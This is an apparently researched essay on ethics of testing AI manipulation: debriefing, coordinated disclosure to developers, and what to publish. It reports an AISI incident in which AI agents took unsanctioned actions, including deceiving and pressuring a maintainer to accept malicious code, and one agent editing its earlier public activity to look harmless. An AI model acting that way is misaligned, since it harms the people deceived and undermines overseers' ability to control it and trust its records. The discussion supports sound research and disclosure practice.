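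Participants mostly stopped misjudging themselves when the researchers also explained this tendency to them. A tester can add such an explanation to a debriefing message with almost no extra work. The finding about observers is less comforting, because people who read a forum thread are in a similar position.

Recent evidence on AI is more encouraging. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model that argued for or against it. In three of the experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence.

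Participants who had heard the case for the theory then went through a two-stage debriefing. First they read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. Next they talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions and rebutted the false claims one by one.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points, and the debriefing then lowered it by 19.2. With the standard version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4. Both groups ended up slightly more sceptical than they had started. The fourth experiment used newer models, two of which raised belief by more than 20 points. The debriefing reversed the effect there too, even though the older GPT-4o still delivered it.

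These results are compatible with the older finding. Ross and colleagues only took the false evidence away, whereas Costello and colleagues also gave people arguments against the belief, which probably explains why belief fell below its starting point. In the first experiment, a model that argued against the theory from the outset lowered belief by 12.1 points, and the debriefing included a similar conversation. Pushing belief below its starting point does little harm when the belief is that the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, but after a test about tax policy it would leave people with a political opinion that came from the tester's correction.

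A covert tester could not count on the same success. Costello's participants had consented to a study that warned them about inaccurate information, and they knew they were talking to an AI. They received the correction within minutes and could not finish the study without it. On r/changemyview, the first targets waited about five months for an announcement and the last waited at least 40 days. Any of them could have missed it. Costello and colleagues also took their final measurement right after the correction, so it is unknown whether the false belief later returned.

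No group in these experiments received only the written notice, which is all that most targets of a covert test would get. A notice is probably less effective than a conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI that argued against those views reduced belief more than reading a fact sheet or chatting with an AI about an irrelevant topic. One to two months later, some analyses found lower belief in other conspiracy theories and some did not.

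A tester could offer a corrective conversation with an AI to any target who wants one, but should also have a person available. People who have just learned that an AI deceived them may not want to talk to another, and Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI less were harder to persuade in either direction.

Testers need to tell people what the AI left out as well as what it got wrong, because a list of false claims will not correct everything. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.55 points. The model had picked out suggestive facts and left out the context.

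In the first experiment, hearing the case for one theory also increased participants' trust in AI and their belief in other theories they had not discussed. Neither was measured after the debriefing, so a correction that works on the original topic could leave both effects in place.

Choices may be harder to reverse than beliefs. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, most e-book shoppers kept their original choice after the correction, though many may have done so because they liked the book.

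### Can a debriefing do harm?

A debriefing may reveal a deception that nobody had noticed. An online poster who found comfort in talking to a fellow survivor loses that comfort on learning that the survivor was software, and may hesitate to confide in the next survivor. The poster would have felt fine if the researchers had said nothing, so the debriefing can seem more harmful than the deception.

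A public notice is enough when the exposure was very small. For example, writing to thousands of software developers to tell them that somebody inflated a download count would probably waste more of their time than the false count did.

The argument is much weaker for a test of manipulation. A tester who intends to publish cannot keep the secret, so the target will hear about the deception from either the tester or a journalist. Until then, the target may act on a false belief about, say, a medical treatment. The tester is also a poor judge of whether silence is kind, because the tester benefits from it. People who don't know they were deceived don't complain or withdraw their data.

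Testers should find out before the test whether the truth is likely to devastate people. An ethics committee can ask for the debriefing message along with the study plan, and have the tester ask volunteers from a similar forum how they would feel about receiving it. Their answers would be hypothetical, but if they reacted with hostility to one feature of the test, such as an invented trauma, the tester could remove it. The committee should also decide in advance what to do about a target who seems to be in crisis. It might delay that person's message until someone trained can talk to them.

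The wording of a debriefing message can reduce the embarrassment of having been fooled. It should make clear that the researchers deliberately hid the AI and that the target was not at fault for failing to notice it.

### The AI Security Institute's unplanned test

People can also end up in a test that nobody meant to run on them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own, could solve a hacking challenge. Some of the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test, including an attempt to deceive and pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* describe the response:

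| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 to 28 July | The agents took the unsanctioned actions |
| 28 July, morning | Security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and within an hour staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines |
| 28 July, later | AISI disabled access to the models and briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Before 4 August | AISI notified GitHub, where the maintainer's project was hosted |
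| 4 August | AISI published its report |

AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), AISI contacted both the maintainer and a student who had warned the maintainer about the code, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were involved.

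The student, Sinan Can Demir, told Reuters (2026) that he had thought the agent was human and had begun to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He was shocked when AISI told him the truth. He had been right about the code, but he still had a false belief about who he had been arguing with, and AISI was in the best position to correct it. This would have been true even if he had consented. Reuters does not say when AISI contacted him.

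AISI published a week after it discovered the problem, much sooner than the members of r/changemyview learned about the experiment on them. This comparison is somewhat generous to AISI, which had fewer people to reach and no experiment that depended on keeping them unaware.

People can't be told about an exposure until someone detects it. AISI relied on general security monitoring, and it acknowledges that a system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran could have caught the agents sooner. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares this with an incident Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which AI agents reached the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The earliest intrusion happened in April, but Anthropic didn't notify the organisations until 27 July. It found the intrusions by reviewing 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

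To work out whom to tell, AISI reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs, using software and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Testers need records like these, stored where the AI cannot change them. Lowenstein Sandler points out that one agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, so the public page no longer reliably showed what people had read. Removing the agents' material from GitHub was sensible, but anyone they deceived should be able to ask for a copy of what the agents wrote to them.

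GitHub's help also made it possible to reach people who used pseudonyms, since a platform can contact its own users without telling the tester who they are. A covert tester could arrange this with the platform in advance. So could anyone who gives an AI agent open access to the internet, because the agent may contact strangers even if the test isn't about persuasion.

Offering to withdraw people's data makes less sense after an accident. AISI could hardly delete its record of the incident, because other evaluators need to learn from it. But AISI could leave out people's names, and Demir appears in its report only as "PERSON_C". That left him free to decide whether to talk to a journalist.

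On 4 August, AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident, but the two had not agreed on the scope. No review appears to be public yet. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published its own study of why the models behaved as they did, and noted that Anthropic had carried out a separate analysis. Both organisations have a stake in the answer, since AISI ran the test and Anthropic developed the model that took most of the actions. An outside reviewer could also ask the people AISI contacted whether the notice came soon enough and answered their questions.

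## Reporting the finding to developers and platforms

After its accident, AISI had to inform the companies whose models and website were involved, as well as the people its agents had contacted. A tester with evidence that a model manipulates people has a similar set of parties to inform. The developer may be able to change the model, and the platform may be able to find accounts that use it, but both need details that could help someone else copy the method. Security researchers pass on such details through a process called coordinated disclosure. Much of that process suits manipulation findings, but the parts that depend on a fix suit them poorly.

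### The stages of coordinated disclosure

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts ISO/IEC 30111:2019, an international standard for how companies handle reports of software flaws. It has six stages:

1. Discovery: a finder identifies the flaw.
2. Reporting: the finder, or someone acting for them, writes to the vendor (the company responsible for the product) or to a coordinator, a third party that helps the two sides work together.
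3. Validation and prioritisation: the recipient checks the report and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remediation: the vendor prepares and tests a fix, and the reporter confirms that it works.
5. Public awareness: those involved publish the flaw and its remedy.
6. Deployment: the people who run the product install the fix.

Publication comes before deployment because owners of affected machines need to know there is something to install. A coordinator is most useful when several vendors share a flaw and must respond together.

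These stages have no deadlines, so some reporters set their own. Google Project Zero (2019) gives a vendor 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. A vendor that commits to a fix within 14 days of the deadline can get an extension. Otherwise the team publishes the details on day 90. The vendor gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw to harm people. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, the team publishes its report without waiting for the deadline.

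For over a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took more than six months, so the team adopted deadlines. Of 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 96.9% within 90 days or the extension.

In July 2025 the team also began to announce each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the page that tracks these reports, still showed 90-day deadlines for new reports. It also listed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which shows that a deadline can expose a delay but can't force a vendor to finish a repair.

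AI developers also report flaws in others' software, and at least one has avoided fixed dates for publishing them. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company normally publishes a flaw only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the vendor does not respond or act diligently, or if publication is essential to protect people. A tester who reports a manipulation finding to OpenAI could fairly ask for the same terms.

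### Matching the stages to a manipulation finding

| Element | Software flaw | Manipulation finding |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The company that maintains the code | The model's developer, the company that built a product on it, or the platform |
| Proof | Code that triggers the flaw | Transcripts with a frequency, and a measured change in volunteers |
| Fix | A patch | New training, instructions or filters, and removal of accounts |
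| Check on the fix | Run the code again | Many fresh conversations, and perhaps another study with volunteers |
| Deployment | Owners install the patch | Immediate for a hosted model, unenforceable for a downloaded one |
| Deadline | Often 90 days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw | No settled convention |
| People already affected | May need separate help from the vendor | Need a debriefing whatever the developer does |

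The vendor is whoever can change the behaviour, and the tester may have to work out who that is. If a shop's chatbot invents a closing date for a sale because the shop told it to push customers, the shop can fix the problem quickly. If the model does this for every shop, the report belongs with the model's developer. In the r/changemyview experiment, the accounts used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all three developers and Reddit could have acted on a report. The developers could have learned most from the transcripts and from the false claim of consent in the profiling prompt, while Reddit needed the account names and the pattern of posting times.

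Proof is harder because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Longpre and colleagues also point out that users often can't see which version of a hosted model they are using, and that a problem may be impossible to reproduce after the company changes something. A flaw report therefore has to record the model version, the settings, the dates, whether the tester used a website or a programming interface, how many conversations were run, and how many of them contained the tactic. The developer can repeat those conversations in an hour or so. Testing the effect on people again would take a new study, so the tester should share the questionnaires and all the data that participants agreed to release.

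Unlike most software defects, a model's persuasiveness has good uses, such as writing a charity appeal or practising for a debate. A developer can make a manipulative tactic less common or refuse certain uses, but could also overcorrect. A model that refuses to argue for anything would pass every manipulation test but be useless for honest argument, so a retest should check that the model can still make a fair case.

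The behaviour appears in only some conversations, so the tester and the developer need to agree on how rare it must become before the problem counts as fixed. As with an ethics committee reading sample drafts, 300 conversations without the behaviour are reasonable evidence that its rate has fallen below 1%, provided they resemble the ones in which the problem first appeared.

Transcripts show what the model writes, but the tactics in its replies are an unreliable guide to its effect on people. Measuring that effect directly is expensive, because a tester needs about 485 volunteers in each of two groups to find out whether a patched model still moves opinions by 0.18 standard deviations. It makes sense to test fixes on transcripts until one looks good and then run a single study with volunteers, which the developer should pay for.

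A fix is easier to deploy than a security patch if the model runs on the developer's own computers, since every user gets the new version at once. It is much harder to deploy if people have downloaded the model, because a propagandist who runs a copy wants to keep the flaw, unlike the owner of a flawed web server, who usually wants the patch. Meta, for example, could not have withdrawn Llama 3.1 405B from anyone who already had a copy. Only the platform can then do much, by detecting the propagandists' accounts, and their operators will adapt to whatever it detects.

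Even if a developer fixes a manipulative model completely, the fix does not correct the false beliefs of people the model has already persuaded.

### Finding someone to receive the report

A tester who has worked out who should act still needs a way to reach them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They found five problems:

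- Reporters struggle to find the right channel, and many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had one.
- The systems accept different kinds of flaw, define them unclearly and sort them into incompatible categories.
- The forms have anywhere from 7 fields to 53, and many omit details that developers need.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on, even when other companies' models probably have the same flaw.
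- Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse.

The most serious problem for manipulation findings is that some programmes accept only security vulnerabilities and send complaints about what a model says elsewhere. A careful study of manipulation could end up in the same queue as a complaint about an offensive joke. The forms also tend to omit the question that matters most for an embargo, which is whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included it.

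FLARE-AI, the reporting form that came out of this work, accepts any kind of AI flaw and has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, then whether someone with bad intent could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, though an appendix to the paper puts the question about abuse material first. The system refuses to accept such material and redirects it to the authorities. The answers about harm and intent determine whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

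Some manipulation findings fit these types easily. If a tester has shown in private that a model will guilt-trip people on request, the flaw is presumably a vulnerability, because a malicious person could use it but it hasn't harmed anyone yet. A model that creates false urgency unprompted looks more like a hazard, at least until there is evidence that it has harmed a user.

A covert test that changed people's minds is harder to classify, because the reporter has already caused harm. The tester should answer "yes" to the first question and state in the description that the test caused the harm, how many people it reached and whether they know about it. Answering "no" because the harm happened during research would mislead the recipient. The answer for a test with consent is usually "no", since the volunteers agreed to take part and received a correction, but the tester should mention any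 sign that ordinary users have had the same experience.

The form also has fields for two severity ratings, one for individuals and one for society. Longpre and colleagues separated them after researchers pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation can seem minor in one conversation and become severe at scale. Similarly, a manipulative nudge that moves each person by one point out of 100 hardly matters to any of them, but it could affect a close election if millions of people receive it.

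Testers can use FLARE-AI to write and download a structured report, but they should still send it to each developer directly. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), which announced the tool's release on 1 July, described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

Sending one report to many recipients also has drawbacks. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor, because sharing under an embargo had increased the risk of leaks and slowed fixes. For a manipulation finding, the sensible compromise is to send the full method only to companies that can act on it and to give incident databases a version that omits the method. Longpre and colleagues plan a similar division, giving developers the technical details and databases only what is public.

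### Whether developers treat manipulation as a tracked risk

A report is more likely to get attention if it concerns a risk that the company has promised to manage. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, in September of that year. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, sets one threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

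Google calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The same version introduced lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. These cover models that might escape human control and weapons such as biological agents, but not manipulation. A finding that Gemini misleads some shoppers would therefore fall below the only threshold for manipulation.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025, arguing that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The company said it would address the risk through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society may well need to respond to persuasive AI too, but that this does not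 relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

OpenAI was still applying that framework when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. It had promised in August to revise the framework, but the changes it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concerned monitoring, alignment and security.

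Manipulation does appear in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company wrote to show how it complies with the law. The framework covers four "systemic" risks, including harmful manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess the same four in every case, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. OpenAI defines three levels of danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation.

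| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| In the company's main safety framework? | Yes, since September 2025 | No, since April 2025 |
| In another current framework? | Not needed | Yes, since May 2026 |
| Threshold | One, exploratory | None |
| Preferred method | Tests before release, then monitoring | Monitoring after release |

OpenAI argues that many of these risks, such as influence operations, are better handled by monitoring a model in use than by testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for a propaganda campaign, which involves networks of accounts that no test of the model alone would reveal. It is less convincing for a model that manipulates ordinary users during ordinary conversations, because users who don't notice the manipulation won't complain about it and their accounts don't look suspicious. Outside studies are most useful in cases like this, where monitoring is weakest. OpenAI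 lists external reporting forms, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of an incident.

A tester can use these documents to explain why the report deserves attention, but shouldn't stretch the evidence to meet a severe-harm threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses from one incident, and a study of a few hundred volunteers can't demonstrate harm on that scale. It is better to point to the behaviour the company has said it does not want and give an honest estimate of how often it occurs.

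### When the embargo and the debriefing conflict

An embargo delays publication to protect users, but the targets of a test should hear the truth promptly. If a tester followed the security routine literally after a covert test about medical treatment, the targets could be left believing a false claim for 90 days to protect other people.

The two duties conflict less than this suggests, because a debriefing does not have to include the instructions that produced the messages. Google Project Zero relies on the same distinction when it announces that a flaw exists but withholds the technical details, on the grounds that the announcement alone is of little use to an attacker.

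Debriefing can still conflict with an embargo because targets are free to talk. One of them may post the debriefing message online, and journalists may call the developer before it has a fix. That is uncomfortable for the developer, but an embargo exists to protect users, and the developer's reputation is a poor reason to keep anyone deceived.

The value of an embargo also depends on the flaw. If a model manipulates people only when given particular instructions, publishing those instructions would help imitators, so it makes sense to withhold them while the developer works on a fix. If the model manipulates ordinary users unprompted, there is no attacker to hide the flaw from, and users who are already being harmed could protect themselves if they knew about it. The nearest precedent in security is the seven-day limit on embargoes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

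| Order of notice | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, then developer and platform | Ends the deception soonest, and no company can press for a delay | The companies may hear of it from the press and lose time |
| Developer and platform, then targets within a day or two | Lets the companies save their records and prepare for questions | Gives them a chance to press for a delay |
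| Everyone on the same day | Nobody hears a garbled version from someone else | Any mistake in the account reaches everyone at once |
| Developer, then a fix, then targets | Least risk that the method leaks | Leaves targets deceived for weeks or months for the benefit of others |

For most tests, it seems best to tell the companies shortly before the targets. The head start helps because companies may delete conversation records after a while, and a platform may need to keep the accounts visible until the tester has added notices to the threads. The tester should tell the companies when the targets will hear and should not ask for permission. If the developer's terms restrict disclosure, the tester should already have agreed on an exception.

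A longer delay is occasionally justified. For example, a test might uncover criminals using the same method to steal people's savings. Telling hundreds of targets could warn the criminals before the platform had frozen their accounts, so waiting a few days would protect more people than it harmed. The tester should ask the ethics committee to approve such a delay and set an end date, because a developer can always find a reason to extend it.

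Studies with consent mostly avoid the problem. In the research Google DeepMind (2026) describes, participants were debriefed at the end of their session, before the researchers had a finding to report. But a debriefing can only correct the deception researchers know about, and the later analysis may reveal that the model also deceived people in ways nobody had planned.

### An invented timetable

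In this invented example, a university team recruits 600 volunteers to plan their retirement savings with a budgeting chatbot. One company already sells the chatbot, and another developed its underlying model. The volunteers consent to a study of whether the chatbot's advice changes their plans, and each gets a debriefing when their session ends.

The team reads the transcripts and finds that in 48 conversations (8%), the chatbot invented a tax deadline and urged the volunteer to move money before it passed. The true rate is probably between 6% and 10%. Volunteers who saw a false deadline increased their planned savings more than the rest, but the team can't be sure the deadline was the cause, because volunteers weren't randomly assigned to see one.

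| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A colleague who did not run the study checks the transcripts and gets the same behaviour in new conversations without volunteers |
| 1 | The team sends its first report to the developer and the chatbot company, and tells them that volunteers will hear on day 2 and that full publication will follow by day 91 |
| 2 | The team sends a second debriefing: a specific correction to the 48 volunteers and a general notice to the other 552 |
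| 8 | The team publishes a short warning that the chatbot may invent tax deadlines and that users should check them |
| 15 | The developer replies that it has reproduced the problem |
| 60 | The developer releases a new version |
| 75 | The team finishes 300 new conversations without volunteers and finds no false deadlines |
| 76 | The team publishes the full study with the developer's response |
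| 91 | Deadline, which no longer matters |

The second debriefing can't wait for the developer because some of the 48 people may be about to move real money. The warning goes out on day 8, a week after the report, following the rule for flaws that are already causing harm. It leaves out the kinds of question that most often led to false deadlines, since a dishonest seller could use them.

At the old rate, the team would have expected the model to invent about 24 deadlines in the 300 new conversations. The team publishes the day after finishing them. A software researcher would allow 30 days for users to install a patch, but customers of a hosted chatbot get the new version automatically. A delay would make sense if other companies were still using the old model and needed time to switch.

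If the developer never answers, the team still sends the messages on day 2 and the warning on day 8, because neither depended on a reply. On day 8 it also resends the report through another channel, in case the first copy went to the wrong inbox. By day 15 it has turned to others who can help. The chatbot company could add an instruction or a filter against invented deadlines without the developer's help. CERT/CC takes reports about any company's systems, though its form is for vulnerabilities and it might decline a manipulation case. A financial regulator might be interested in false tax deadlines even if it has no particular interest in AI.

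On day 60 the team sends both companies a draft of the paper and invites corrections. On day 91 it publishes the paper, listing the dates of its messages and stating that the developer did not reply. If the developer had answered on day 15 that it saw nothing to fix, the team could have published then, as Google Project Zero does after a refusal. A request for more time would justify up to 14 extra days, but only if it came with a firm release date for the fix.

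Publishing a manipulation finding before it is fixed is riskier than publishing an unfixed software flaw. Google Project Zero argues that revealing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, since each report usually covers one part of an attack and the rest takes skill and money to build. A manipulative prompt may only need to be pasted. If the developer hasn't responded by day 91, the team is entitled to publish its finding, but that doesn't justify printing the instructions that make the model manipulate people more often.

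## Deciding what to publish

A tester who has warned the developer, the platform and the targets still has to decide what goes into the paper. The tester may hold back a result because it would help people who want to manipulate others, or because the tester treated people too badly to deserve to publish it. Either reason can apply without the other. A study with well-informed volunteers could produce instructions that any swindler can paste into a chatbot, and a covert test that deceived hundreds of people could produce nothing useful to a swindler because nobody changed their mind.

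Deceiving people in a test and publishing prompts that others could misuse are separate problems, so apologising to those people and leaving the prompts out of the paper each address only one of them. An argument that answers one objection can also strengthen the other. The University of Zurich defended publication of the r/changemyview results because the insights were important, but important insights about persuasion may also be useful to propagandists. The subreddit's moderators wrote, in the post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the study "demonstrates nothing new", which, if true, would mean that publishing it could hardly be dangerous.

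### GPT-2 and the start of the debate

AI researchers began to argue seriously about whether to publish dangerous results in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes this decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from computer security. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media.

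OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months, from the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the largest, with 1.5 billion. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the gaps gave OpenAI time to study the risks of each size and everyone else time to adapt. Meanwhile, four outside organisations studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. One of them, Cornell University, looked at how easily AI-written disinformation deceives people.

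OpenAI also watched public forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to press coverage of the announcement. They could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

EFF, a digital rights group, objected that withholding GPT-2 kept independent researchers from studying the risks, while powerful actors could build their own model. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published a similar model, partly to show how easy it was. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could reproduce the results.

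The lack of visible misuse may mean that the delay worked, or that the model was never very dangerous. A single release isn't enough to tell which, but it does show that a delay is useful only if someone uses the time to prepare a defence and whoever is delaying keeps control of the material. Stability AI lost control of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the company first offered the model only on its own servers, and the weights (the files needed to run it) leaked 12 days later.

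*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) tried to move the debate beyond a choice between "open" and "closed". It distinguishes three hazards. A product hazard is software that someone can use for harm as it stands. A data hazard is detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that helps people who already have some skill. An attention hazard is the idea itself, which may reach people who had not realised a technology could serve their purposes. The forum talk about GPT-2 looks like a small attention hazard that OpenAI created by warning the public.

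Reducing one hazard can make another worse. A tester who avoids journalists gives fewer scammers the idea of using the method, but platforms may not pay for a defence until the public is worried. Ovadya and Whittlestone therefore treat release as a set of choices about what to share, when, and with whom. They also warn of an "access ratchet", in which a harmful method is hard to withdraw once it is easy to use and people know it is worth using.

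### Whether publication helps defenders or attackers more

Security researchers often assume that publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI researchers adopted this assumption without checking it. They propose comparing how much publication helps people cause harm with how much it helps others prevent it.

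To estimate how much publication would help attackers, a researcher asks:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or from each other?
- Could they understand and use what the paper contains, or would they need a lot of other skill and money?
- Could they turn defensive knowledge into a better attack?

To estimate how much it would help defenders, the researcher asks:

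- Did the defenders already know about the problem?
- How many more people would work on a solution after reading the paper?
- Does an effective solution exist, and how hard is it to put in place everywhere?

The attackers who gain most from published research are those who can use it but could not have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the researcher releases. Code mainly helps people with little skill, while trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

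Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasoned this way, all of them would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose the policy they would like the whole field to follow. A tester can still argue that attackers already have the method, but needs some evidence that they do.

Software flaws usually do well on this test because a patch takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. Other flaws do badly, such as one in master-key locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

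Weaknesses to persuasion, like flaws in locks, can be hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody would want to change. Similarly, a forum could defend itself against invented life stories by banning personal testimony, but many of its members come to read and share that testimony. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so a paper that makes misuse worse might still be worth publishing for other reasons.

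However, attackers already know much of what a persuasion study finds. Swindlers have long invented life stories, so a paper reporting that such stories work would teach them little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of the AI's advantage over expert debaters seems to come from making more claims faster, and anyone who lets a chatbot write at length gets that advantage without reading their paper. Some findings help defenders more than attackers. For example, a regulator can use the finding that showing people a chatbot's instructions halves its effect, while a propagandist gains little from it.

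Findings about how to avoid detection are riskier. The r/changemyview researchers said they started with 34 accounts and that 21 were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A careful comparison of those accounts with the 13 that stayed active would show Reddit what its software had missed, but it would also show spammers how to get past it. Only Reddit can improve that software, so the tester should send the comparison to Reddit and publish only the number of accounts in each group.

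Publishing a detector creates a similar problem, because an attacker with a copy could use it to filter out the fake articles it catches. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the 2019 paper that introduced the fake news generator Grover, reports that the articles left after this kind of filtering were harder to detect. The detector recovered only after training on many of them.

### Sorting the outputs of a study

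A persuasion study produces several things that a tester can release separately.

| Output | Value to defenders | Value to misusers | Sensible release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result, with its uncertainty | High: shows regulators and platforms how large the problem is | Low, unless the idea is new | Publish |
| Protocol: recruitment, questions and measures | High: others can repeat the study or test a fix | Some: a propagandist could measure a campaign with it | Publish |
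| Prompts that produce manipulation | High for the developer, lower for others | High if they work when pasted | Developer and vetted researchers; describe them in the paper |
| Model tuned to persuade | Some: helps to train detectors | High: needs little skill and nobody can recall it | Supervised access only |
| Transcripts | High: show the tactics in use | Some: a stock of tested arguments | The AI's side, plus people's replies if they agree |
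| Traits inferred about targets | Almost none | High: a ready-made list for targeting | Delete, after offering people their own profiles |

Publishing the protocol involves a trade-off. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that people who misuse a technology may give it up if they can't tell whether it works, and a good way to measure persuasion would help them find out. But it helps developers and regulators more, because they need comparable results from many models, while swindlers can already judge their success by how much money they take.

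A tester should also consider the outputs together, because two harmless-looking pieces of research can become dangerous when combined. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "composition problem." For example, someone could build a targeting system from a paper on guessing people's politics from their posts and another on which arguments work on each party's supporters.

Supervised access is hard to run. The Grover team gave its largest model to researchers who asked by email, and released it to everyone several months later. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe checks on such requests as "error-prone ad-hoc Googling" and want shared institutions to take over the work. A university without such help could keep a tuned model on its own computers and let approved researchers send it questions instead of giving them a copy.

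Google DeepMind made an unusually full release. The company says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that it is publishing everything needed to run studies with people using the same method. The appendices to the paper by Akbulut and colleagues contain the policy arguments, the invented investment funds and supplements, the survey questions, the definitions of eight manipulative tactics and the instructions for the synthetic participants. The researchers said only that they aim to release their data.

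Most of this material is safe to share. A list of fictitious supplements, for example, wouldn't help anyone sell real ones. The definitions of manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, are more sensitive because someone could turn them into a manipulative prompt with little extra work. But swindlers already know these tactics, and telling Gemini to use them on policy questions did not make it significantly more persuasive. Withholding the definitions would have protected hardly anyone and would have prevented other researchers from checking how DeepMind counted manipulation.

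Outsiders have most of what they would need to copy the r/changemyview experiment, but not enough to check it. The researchers' abstract describes how they generated and selected replies in enough detail for a competent programmer to build something similar. Journalists printed part of the profiling prompt, and anyone can read the archive of comments. However, the full analysis never appeared, and neither did a record of which comment belonged to which condition.

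### The case for suppressing wrongly obtained results

The r/changemyview moderators opposed publication mainly to deter similar intrusions. They wrote that publication "would dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers" and that losing the paper was a reasonable consequence of violating a community. The threat of losing a paper should matter to academics, who need publications to get jobs and grants, but it does not deter a company that never meant to publish.

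Deterrence could also backfire. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment themselves, and if admitting to an experiment prevents a team from publishing, the next team may disclose less. A journal can reduce this problem by considering papers on covert tests only if the researchers disclosed the tests promptly, so that hiding a test would also rule out publication.

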